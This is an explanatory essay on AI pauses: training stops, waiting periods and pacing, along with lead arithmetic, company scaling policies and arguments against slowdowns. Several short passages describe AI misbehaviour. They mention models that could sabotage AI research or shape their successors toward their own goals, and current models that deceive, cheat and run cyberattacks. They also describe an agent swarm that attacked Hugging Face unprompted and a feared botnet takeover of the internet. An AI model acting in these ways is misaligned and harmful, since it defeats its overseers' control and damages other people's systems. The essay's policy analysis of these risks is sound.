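# How competition between firms and states limits the length of an AI pause

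## What an AI pause is, and what limits its length

An AI pause is a deliberate, temporary halt to training or using more capable artificial intelligence models. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, the heads of the leading laboratories did not sign.

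By 2026 some people at the leading AI companies had become more open to a slowdown. In July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build the tools that a slowdown would need (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, but in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The employees said they had turned to a government because each company and each country is under intense pressure from its competitors not to slow down alone. That pressure may determine how long any pause can last.

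### Frontier models, compute and AI that builds AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Building one mainly requires compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan divides a company's compute into three uses. Some serves customers, and some goes to capability research, which trains stronger models and runs the experiments that lead to better methods. The rest goes to safety research, which includes getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend, working out what happens inside them, and testing them. All three use the same chips, so a company can do more of one only by doing less of another or by buying more chips. Companies keep buying more, and the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about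 every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, a company that stopped training for a year would have four times as much compute when it restarted.

AI models can also do capability research, or parts of it. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop their successors, which then develop theirs, so progress may speed up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says that no such system exists yet and that building one is not inevitable. Many degrees of automation are possible short of that point. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, while people still chose most of the goals. It is unclear how much faster research would go if AI did all of it. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI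 R&D?*, from the think tank IFP, found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far that would accelerate AI or how dangerous it would be.

Many people who want extra time want it just before that threshold, partly because events may move very quickly afterwards. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines a milestone called the Automated Coder as the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. In an example in *How to pace the US frontier*, the group assumes that development at full speed would take eighteen months to get from that milestone to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Models that do AI research could also sabotage it or shape the next model to serve their own ends, and a company that had already handed over its research might not notice.

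In Amodei's view, the time gained by a pause would also be more useful now than in 2023. He thinks a pause made little sense then, because studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study them to learn how such behaviour arises and what prevents it.

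A pause is hard to time because researchers have no reliable way to predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes halting early. The AI Futures Project favours slowing aggressively from about the Automated Coder milestone onwards, but concedes that by the time everyone agrees the milestone has passed, more dangerous ones may have passed too.

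### Four things that people call a pause

People use "pause" for at least four measures, which differ in how much they delay and in what a rival gains from them.

One kind of pause stops training, as the 2023 letter asked. The AI Futures Project suggests a simple way for a government to enforce this: require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, which leaves none for training. Some progress would still continue, since companies could stockpile data for later training and their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. Gan also considers a version in which the compute freed by the stop goes to safety research.

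Postponing a single training run is a much smaller step. Anthropic disclosed such a delay in November 2026, which Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The delay lasted six weeks, but other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

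**Delaying a release** means holding a finished model back from some or all customers, though the developer may be using it internally. The US government brought about such delays in the summer of 2026, when, as Nolan reported, officials' concerns led OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. A delay protects the public from people who would misuse the model, but it does little about dangers inside the company and need not slow the company's research. It may even lengthen the developer's lead, because rivals without access to the model cannot train their own models on its outputs, a shortcut known as distillation.

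**Barring new models from AI research.** Training continues and customers may get the new model, but for some months the company may not use it to build the next one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days; the AI Futures Project suggests nine months. The bar slows a company only to the extent that AI contributes to its research, which ought to make it easier for sceptics of recursive self-improvement to accept. Auditors would have to decide, though, which uses of a model count as AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland estimates that the same rule, kept up throughout the automation of AI research, would delay the main milestones by a median of two to four weeks, far more than he estimates for the six-week training delay.

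**Pacing** slows the overall rate of AI development. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A government could impose it by reserving compute for other purposes. In the AI Futures Project's example, companies must use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5 percent for everything else. The group would prefer a ceiling on risk, though it thinks this would be hard to run well. Outside assessors would judge whether a company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe exceeded a limit such as 1 percent per month.

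Calendar time is therefore a poor measure of a pause's length. Stopping one training run for six weeks is very different from stopping all capability research for six weeks, and pacing may have no end date at all. Gan uses a better measure, the number of months by which a given level of capability arrives later than it would have at full speed. This works for all of these kinds of pause except a delayed release that leaves research untouched.

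### Who could impose a pause, and who pushes against it

A single company can pause at any time, but Anthropic doubts that this would achieve much, since it would change which company is in front without creating the wider deliberation Anthropic thinks is missing. Several companies could also agree to pause together. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses certain work and notifies the others, who then pause work on similar models. Public pressure alone might hold such a scheme together, or the companies could sign a contract. A contract raises problems under competition law, because antitrust authorities commonly object to agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A company that pauses entirely on its own is unlikely to have that problem, according to *Enabling Frontier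 Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

One government can require every company on its territory to pause, and the AI Futures Project believes the United States could do so now with little preparation. Pausing companies abroad as well takes several governments acting together, and the longest proposed pauses are of this kind. In a scenario discussed in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China freeze frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. A joint pause is much more demanding than a national one. Anthropic notes that the governments must agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates, and that each must be able to verify that the others have stopped.

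Of the three sources of pressure to keep going, rival companies are the most immediate. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that a company that pauses while the others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by continuing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stopped. The term fits only if a company would continue even after its rivals had verifiably stopped. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down in that case. If that is true, the problem is one of trust and is easier to solve.

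Investors have funded AI companies in the expectation of rapid progress. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them extending years into the future, while it prepared to sell shares to the public. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to AI. A company that stopped training but kept serving customers would keep its present income, but it would risk the larger income its investors expect from later models and would still have to pay for chips.

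The rest of the pressure to keep a pause short comes from competition between states. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins".

### The best length and the feasible length

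Much of the argument about AI pauses confuses how long a pause should last with how long one could last.

The best length depends on how people would use the time and what they would lose by waiting. Gan distinguishes the risk of each step up to a stronger model, which a pause removes while it lasts, from the risk of models already in use, which keeps accumulating. A pause in which nobody learns anything therefore postpones the first risk and adds to the second. A short delay provides a good deal of protection if safety research is productive, but the same protection may take years if the research is weak, and nobody has measured which is the case.

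Delay also does harm, for example by postponing cures for disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the interests of people now alive, who will die without some great advance in medicine. He finds that under many assumptions it is best to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

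The feasible length of a pause is how long it could last given how rivals, investors and governments would react. It may be far shorter than the best length. Lifland thinks it is for a country acting alone, because he writes that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". The argument for this conclusion has three premises.

1. Rivals are close behind the leader.
2. They will not stop if the leader stops.
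3. Being overtaken is worse than going on.
4. Therefore only a short pause is possible.

In this argument, rivals are close behind the leader and will not stop, so a follower will catch up if the leader pauses. The leader would resume by then to avoid being overtaken. The lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability, and a pause can last about that long.

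Each premise needs qualification. The size of the lead depends partly on whether the leader keeps going, because followers save effort by staying close behind. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, since Chinese developers would have no newer American models to learn from. Rivals that would not stop on their own may stop if they have signed an agreement and can check that the others are keeping it.

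"Worse" can mean worse for the company, for the country or for the world. If the people in charge fear being overtaken, rightly or wrongly, that is enough to predict a short pause. Recommending a short pause requires showing that their fear is justified, and someone who expects hastily built AI to escape control no matter who builds it will not accept that. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, applies to both claims. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely, apply only to whether a pause is desirable.

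People who accept the argument conclude that a leader should use the months by which it is ahead for safety work instead of further capability work, and then resume. Opponents of any deliberate slowdown think even this is a mistake, because it gives up definite benefits and part of the lead for an uncertain gain in safety. Advocates of an agreement between rivals deny that the others must keep going, and think the United States and China could together make a pause last for years.

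## The case that a developer can pause only for as long as its lead lasts

Amodei has argued more fully than any other head of an AI company that a leader can slow down only as much as its lead allows. In a September 2026 essay, quoted in Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he wrote, "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have", meaning their lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slowed by more than that lead, he argued, projects associated with the Party would continue at full speed and pull ahead.

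Before Dario Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, he had already agreed that China would jump ahead if the United States held itself back, in a February 2025 interview with Schneider (*Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*). In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he allowed for a slight slowdown, in which democracies would deny chips to autocracies for a few years and use the resulting buffer to build AI more carefully. In June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause*, 2026). Anthropic warned that without global coordination, companies and governments would have to make safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure.

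By September Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His view of China had not changed, so he still wanted the slowdown to fit within the American lead.

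### A company's lead and a country's lead

Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to an Associated Press report on the website of the television station WPXI.

A company that slows down alone can do so only for as long as its lead over its nearest rival lasts, which is a few months at best. If all the American companies slow down together, none of them overtakes another, and they can slow down for as long as their longer lead over China lasts. Amodei's proposal for coordination among companies in democratic countries would achieve this. Competition law is an obstacle, so the companies would need the government's help. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver. He also proposes negotiating with China in stages,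 which could in principle remove the limit on the length of a pause altogether.

Anthropic's CEO wants to lengthen America's lead over China. He would refuse to sell China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models without permission. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes his forecast that such measures, done well, would widen the lead significantly "over the next 3-5 years". Anthropic had already claimed in May that the United States could get 12 to 24 months ahead if it and its allies acted quickly, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên's *Anthropic cho rằng Mỹ có thể dẫn trước Trung Quốc 2 năm*. Its reasoning was partly about safety, because if Chinese and American laboratories were neck and neck, each would feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less.

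Amodei expects these measures to widen the lead over three to five years, but he thinks dangerous swarms could arrive within one year. So American companies that slowed down in 2027 would have to rely on roughly the lead they have now.

Critics have also complained that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. The New Indian Express calls this an unresolved tension, and Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the argument is contradictory. The two aims are logically compatible, because a country can lengthen its lead by hindering its rival while moving more slowly itself. But they are politically difficult to combine, since Amodei wants to negotiate with the government whose companies he wants to hinder. China can also retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American manufacturers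 need, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Amodei wants restrictions because Chinese open-source models threaten Anthropic's business. Anthropic would probably gain from the restrictions, which is a reason to examine Amodei's argument carefully but doesn't show that it's wrong.

### What companies have written into their rules

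Before Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic had made its safety rules depend on its lead. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic used to promise there that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

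The effect of this rule depends on what counts as a significant lead. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a few months is not a significant lead, Anthropic will hardly ever have to pause. If every company adopted the same rule, it would bind at most one of them at any time, and usually none. Anthropic can still slow down voluntarily, as it did in November, when it delayed a training run by six weeks with its rivals close behind.

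OpenAI has a related clause in its Preparedness Framework, which commits it to safeguards against severe harm. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, summarizes this as a rule that OpenAI might have to cut corners if somebody else does. That describes the incentive fairly but leaves out some conditions. OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has released such a system, and it must judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

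Anthropic's clause is about whether to stop and depends on how far behind its rivals are, while OpenAI's is about how carefully to release a model and depends on what a rival has already done. OpenAI could loosen its safeguards even with a year's lead, because its own precautions may protect people less once a dangerous model is public.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety, and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it was worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even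 chance of success within two years.

This promise addresses the lead argument's assumption that followers keep developing AI during a pause. If OpenAI is the follower and keeps its word, the leader can pause for as long as it likes without OpenAI overtaking it. But OpenAI would decide whether the leader's values were good enough and work out the details case by case. The promise also doesn't stop followers that never made one.

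The heads of the other leading companies have said much less than Amodei about how long they would slow down. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that after Amodei's September essay, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right". Supporting a slowdown commits a company to very little until somebody says how large it should be, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman's nor Musk's statement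 endorsed Amodei's whole plan.

### How long a given lead lasts

A little algebra shows how much slowing a lead allows. Call the lead L, measured in months, and call the part of it that the leader insists on keeping M. Let normal speed be 1, so that a developer at normal speed makes one month's progress each month. During the slowdown the follower moves at speed r and the leader at the reduced speed s. The follower therefore gains r − s months on the leader every month. The leader can afford to lose L − M months in total, so the slowdown can last for

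T = (L − M) / (r − s)

months. If the follower slows down as much as the leader does, then r = s, the gap never closes, and the lead sets no limit.

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and wants to keep three months of that lead, while the follower continues at normal speed. The leader can then give up four months. If it stops completely, it loses a month of lead every month, so it can stay stopped for four months. If it drops to half speed, it loses half a month of lead every month, so it can stay at that speed for eight months.

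Going at half speed lets the leader slow down for twice as long as a full stop would, but it delays the leader's capabilities by the same amount. In eight months at half speed the leader makes four months' progress, so it ends up four months behind its original schedule, just as it would after stopping for four months. In general, the slowdown delays the leader's capabilities by (1 − s) × T months, which always equals L − M when the follower keeps going at normal speed. The leader can spread the delay out or take it all at once, but it can't increase it.

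The length of the lead matters for Amodei's hope of "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". With a lead of nine months, the middle of his range for China, American companies could run at half speed for 9/0.5 = 18 months if they used up the whole lead, which sounds like a year or two. A full stop could last only nine months. If they wanted to keep three months of the lead, even half speed could last only a year.

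Working at half speed for eighteen months delays the critical level of capability by nine months, but Amodei was asking for an extra year or two before that level. If a rival doesn't slow down, a developer with a nine-month lead cannot gain that much time without falling behind, whatever speed it chooses. To gain even one extra year, it would need a lead of at least twelve months, plus whatever lead it wanted to keep.

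| Lead (L) | Kept back (M) | Follower's speed (r) | Leader's speed (s) | Slowdown lasts | Capabilities arrive later by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 months | 1 | 0 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 3 months | 1 | 0.5 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 9 months | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 18 months | 9 months |
| 24 months | 3 months | 1 | 0.5 | 42 months | 21 months |
| 7 months | 3 months | 0.5 | 0 | 8 months | 8 months |
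| 9 months | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 18 months | 18 months |

Amodei's extra year or two becomes possible if the lead is much longer than he says it is. With the two-year lead that Anthropic thinks possible, American companies could delay their progress by 21 months and still finish three months ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates a similar lead of one or two years from a tenfold American advantage in compute.

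An extra year or two also becomes possible if the follower slows down when the leader does. Amodei's sentence about the Chinese projects assumes that they would not slow down, but they may have little choice. The AI Futures Project guesses that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. This implies that r, the follower's speed after the leader stops as a fraction of its speed before, is between a third and two thirds. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind now, and thirteen to fourteen if it could not follow American companies closely. If r is one half, a nine-month lead allows a full stop of eighteen months, though the United States would have no lead left at the end.

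The formula assumes that normal speed stays the same, but the follower could also speed up during the pause. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to the report on WPXI's website. If a follower sped up by a similar amount while the leader was stopped, r would be 2, and a leader that could otherwise pause for four months would have to restart after two. Because a leader can't know r in advance, it would have to keep measuring the follower's progress during the pause and be ready to restart early.

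By the same formula, small measures use up a lead much more slowly. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates ask for would affect the race with China by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If that means the leader moves 2 percent more slowly, four months of spare lead would last 200 months. A limited lead is therefore a reason to keep pauses and drastic slowdowns short, but not a reason to oppose testing requirements or safety reports that slow the leader only slightly.

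### Waiting periods

Amodei's concrete proposals are for delays much shorter than a year or two. He wants a legal waiting period that would start at 60 to 90 days, though a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic's own experimental waiting period is 14 days.

The gap between these numbers is roughly what we would expect if a developer can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. If Anthropic paused alone, it could use only its lead over OpenAI and other close rivals, whereas a law that applied to every American company would let them all use the American lead over China.

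Lifland has modelled the proposed law and estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. His estimates are very uncertain, and he generously assumes that the law starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid much of the delay by improving its models in small steps.

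These estimates are close to the four months that a country could pause if it were seven months ahead and wanted to keep a three-month lead. If the lead is that size and China doesn't slow down, the proposed waiting period may therefore be near the longest that Amodei's own argument allows, leaving an agency little room to lengthen it. There is more room if Chinese companies depend heavily on following American ones.

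### How much of the lead to keep

The formula treats M as a known number, but nobody seems to know what it should be. Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States would be more comfortable with pacing if it were further ahead, but none had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead would be enough. Amodei writes that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible", to have "breathing room", but this doesn't specify a size either.

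A leader has good reasons to keep part of its lead in reserve. Estimates of the lead are uncertain, so a leader who thinks it is seven months ahead may be only four months ahead. A company may also need time to get back to full speed after a pause. A cautious government might reasonably keep three months. But if officials add every extra month of lead to the reserve, the time left for a pause (L − M) never grows, however long the lead becomes.

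Qian thinks something like this is already happening. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet many people still describe China as catching up or about to win. They point to other advantages, such as China generating about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that electricity can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips, so it would not let China overtake during a slowdown. If people keep finding new reasons to feel behind, they can always argue for getting ahead before slowing down.

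Officials might behave better during a pause if somebody named in advance the smallest lead the United States should keep. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) offers a reason why that figure could be low. Parrack argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, and that this matters more than a research lead of a few months. As AI improves, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. If that is right, the United States could let its lead in months shrink a lot and still have a good chance of winning it back. Parrack notes that this could fail if China pools its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, or if export controls stop working during the slowdown.

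### Is being overtaken worse than going on?

The argument depends on the premise that the leader ought to restart before a rival passes it. This is the weakest of its three premises, and it is weaker for companies than for countries.

Rodriguez points out that rivals can use each week of a company's delay to win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Amodei has said that even slight restraint would set trillions of dollars of capital against him. These are losses to the company, though, and they might not be bad for the world.

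If a developer loses its lead, the effect on the world depends on whether the company that takes over is less careful. Amodei thinks a careful leader can also influence its competitors, through what he calls the Race to the Top. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some people choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He says this works best if Anthropic is the leading company but still works, less powerfully, if it isn't. He also says that being ahead speeds up the whole field. So by his account, losing first place to another American company would weaken Anthropic's influence but also mean that it speeds up the field less. According to Amodei, Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

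The case is stronger for countries. Amodei told Schneider that very powerful AI would be like a country of 10 million people, each able to win a Nobel Prize in any field. It would bring great advantages in economic growth, science, intelligence work and the control of drone swarms. If an authoritarian government got such AI first, it might use those advantages to dominate everyone else in a way that might be hard to reverse. Anthropic made a similar case in its May paper on two scenarios for 2028, and said the main task for democracies was to avoid wasting the advantage they already had.

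In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". Several further steps separate a slightly better model from military domination. Amodei would have to say which capabilities the lead is in, how big it is, how long it lasts, and why it would outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. If AI becomes so powerful that none of those things matter, Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control it.

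A simple calculation makes Bauschard's last question more precise. Suppose that anybody who builds very powerful AI in a hurry has the same probability p of losing control of it. The world then runs the risk p whether the leader continues or a rival overtakes it after it stops. A rival that overtakes the leader has probability 1 − p of keeping control, in which case the world suffers whatever harm comes from having that rival in front. Being overtaken is therefore worse than continuing by (1 − p) times that harm. This is 90 percent of the harm if p is 10 percent, but only 10 percent of it if p is 90 percent, because whoever was ahead would then probably lose control. Stopping also delays the danger by however long the rival takes to catch up, and people could use that time for safety research.

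This explains much of the disagreement between Amodei and his critics. Amodei believes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices, so for him p is low and almost all the harm of a Chinese lead counts. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to build such systems safely. On that view, p is high, and restarting to stay ahead gains much less.

The probabilities needn't be equal. If a Chinese project would be more reckless than an American one, being overtaken is worse than this calculation implies. If American researchers spent the pause on safety work and published it, the rival might be safer when it caught up than the leader would have been, which favours a longer pause. Both effects are hard to estimate, so a leader's decision depends heavily on its guess about how careful its rival would be.

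Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This seems to conflict with the premise. If letting China overtake is always worse than going on, Anthropic should go on even then, because the Chinese projects would still be running. So he seems to accept the premise only up to some level of risk, beyond which he would rather stop and let others pass, but he gives no figure for that level.

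The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out in time that it could not build AI safely. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included all the relevant parties. If Amodei would, his only objection is that China might not stop, and an agreement that China kept would answer it. If Amodei would not, as Mowshowitz presumes, then he opposes a long pause because of AI's benefits and his confidence in safety, and he would oppose it even if the United States had no rivals. Mowshowitz also doubts that China would push the frontier very far after catching up. A follower that saves effort by copying has nobody left to copy once it catches up, so a leader that let its lead run out might end up level with its rival rather than behind.

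Even Lifland accepts a version of the premise. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". They would then be using up the same lead that Amodei wants to use, and its size would limit how much they could slow down. Unlike Amodei, Lifland wants to find out whether China would stop before assuming that it won't.

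## The case against any deliberate slowdown

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how far American companies should slow down, but both would give up some of the American lead to do it, while others in government and industry would give up none. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. According to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he answered that the United States was leading China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins".

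Four arguments support this position:

- The first country to build very powerful AI wins everything, so no delay is worth the risk of coming second.
- American companies that slow down while China continues only handicap themselves.
- The companies that ask for limits would profit from them.
- Delay costs lives and economic growth, whether or not there is a rival.

Very few people make all four arguments, and some who make one also think a company should stop if it loses control of its models.

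### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump didn't explain what winning would consist of, but his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has been a little more specific. In June he said America's biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). On 8 September he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He added that nothing else, including the large American defence budget, would matter if China pulled away.

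The strongest version of this argument holds even if no one is sure that China is about to win. Suppose each month of delay adds one percentage point to the chance that China wins. If losing the race means losing everything, a three-month pause carries an expected loss of 3 percent of everything, which is an enormous amount to give up for a few months of safety research.

Losing control of AI would also mean losing everything. On the same invented numbers, the three-month pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing control by more than three percentage points. Even someone who accepts that the winner takes all therefore has to weigh the chance of losing the race against the chance of losing control, and Trump has said little about the latter. The Associated Press reports his view that winning would itself help to address the risks. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic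 in September over his fears about AI, told the same reporters that without cooperation the two countries would run the same dangerous race.

Bessent's premise is also narrower than his conclusion. He described what would happen if China pulled away, but American companies that slowed down while keeping their lead would only let China come closer. Bauschard's doubts about whether a modest lead brings military domination apply more strongly to this argument, because Bessent assumes the winner would take everything.

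Calling the race winner-take-all may also make it harder to stop. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-player race in which a larger advantage for the winner leaves fewer situations where any agreement is rational. Chinese officials can hear Bessent's remarks about second place and draw the same conclusion.

### Slowing down alone

"We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Amodei's argument has the same premise.

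Trump and Amodei differ in how much of the lead they would keep, which is M in the formula from the previous section. Trump wants to keep the whole lead, so M equals L and the slowdown lasts zero months, however long the lead is. Amodei would keep less, so M is smaller than L and some months are left for safety work.

A cautious leader has good reasons to keep some of its lead. But rejecting any slowdown requires believing that the ninth month of a nine-month lead is worth more than anything researchers could do with that month. That is plausible if the danger from AI is negligible, but much less so if it is serious, since a lead is of little use to a country that loses control of what it builds.

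Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposes a moratorium because "China will overlap us", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said that the United States would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session. But he also told reporters that he wanted some guardrails, so that AI "doesn't run away", and proposed one big meeting with the industry's leaders. Concern about losing the race doesn't rule out guardrails, because ordinary safety rules might slow the United States by only a percent or two, as Astral Codex Ten's estimate suggested.

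David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of advisers on science and technology, took a position that is hard to reconcile with Trump's. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were scary enough, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". But Anthropic and OpenAI are the two American companies furthest ahead, so if both slowed down a lot, the United States would lose part of the lead that Trump wants to keep. Either Sacks didn't expect them to slow down, or he thinks the country could do without that part of its lead.

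Nothing stops a company from pausing, but a company that pauses alone could do so only for the few months of its lead over its competitors.

### Who would profit from limits

Sacks also accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. The New Indian Express traces the idea to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit.

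In AI, a government might require a certificate for every model above some level of capability. The leading companies could easily pay for the tests, which they would have helped to write. A new company would have to pay the same costs before it had any revenue, and its investors would have to wait longer for a return. If the leaders were also allowed to agree on a maximum rate of progress, their ranking would stay roughly as it was when the rules began, and nobody would need to compete as hard.

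Several officials suspect something of this kind. Bessent told a House committee that there must be no regulatory capture by the large laboratories "because that will stop innovation", and said he wanted more open models instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two main American antitrust authorities, warned the public to be deeply suspicious of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while asking for new rules, according to Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI* (2026), citing Reuters. An agreement between competitors to slow down looks a lot like a cartel, and antitrust officials would be negligent if they took the companies' motives on trust.

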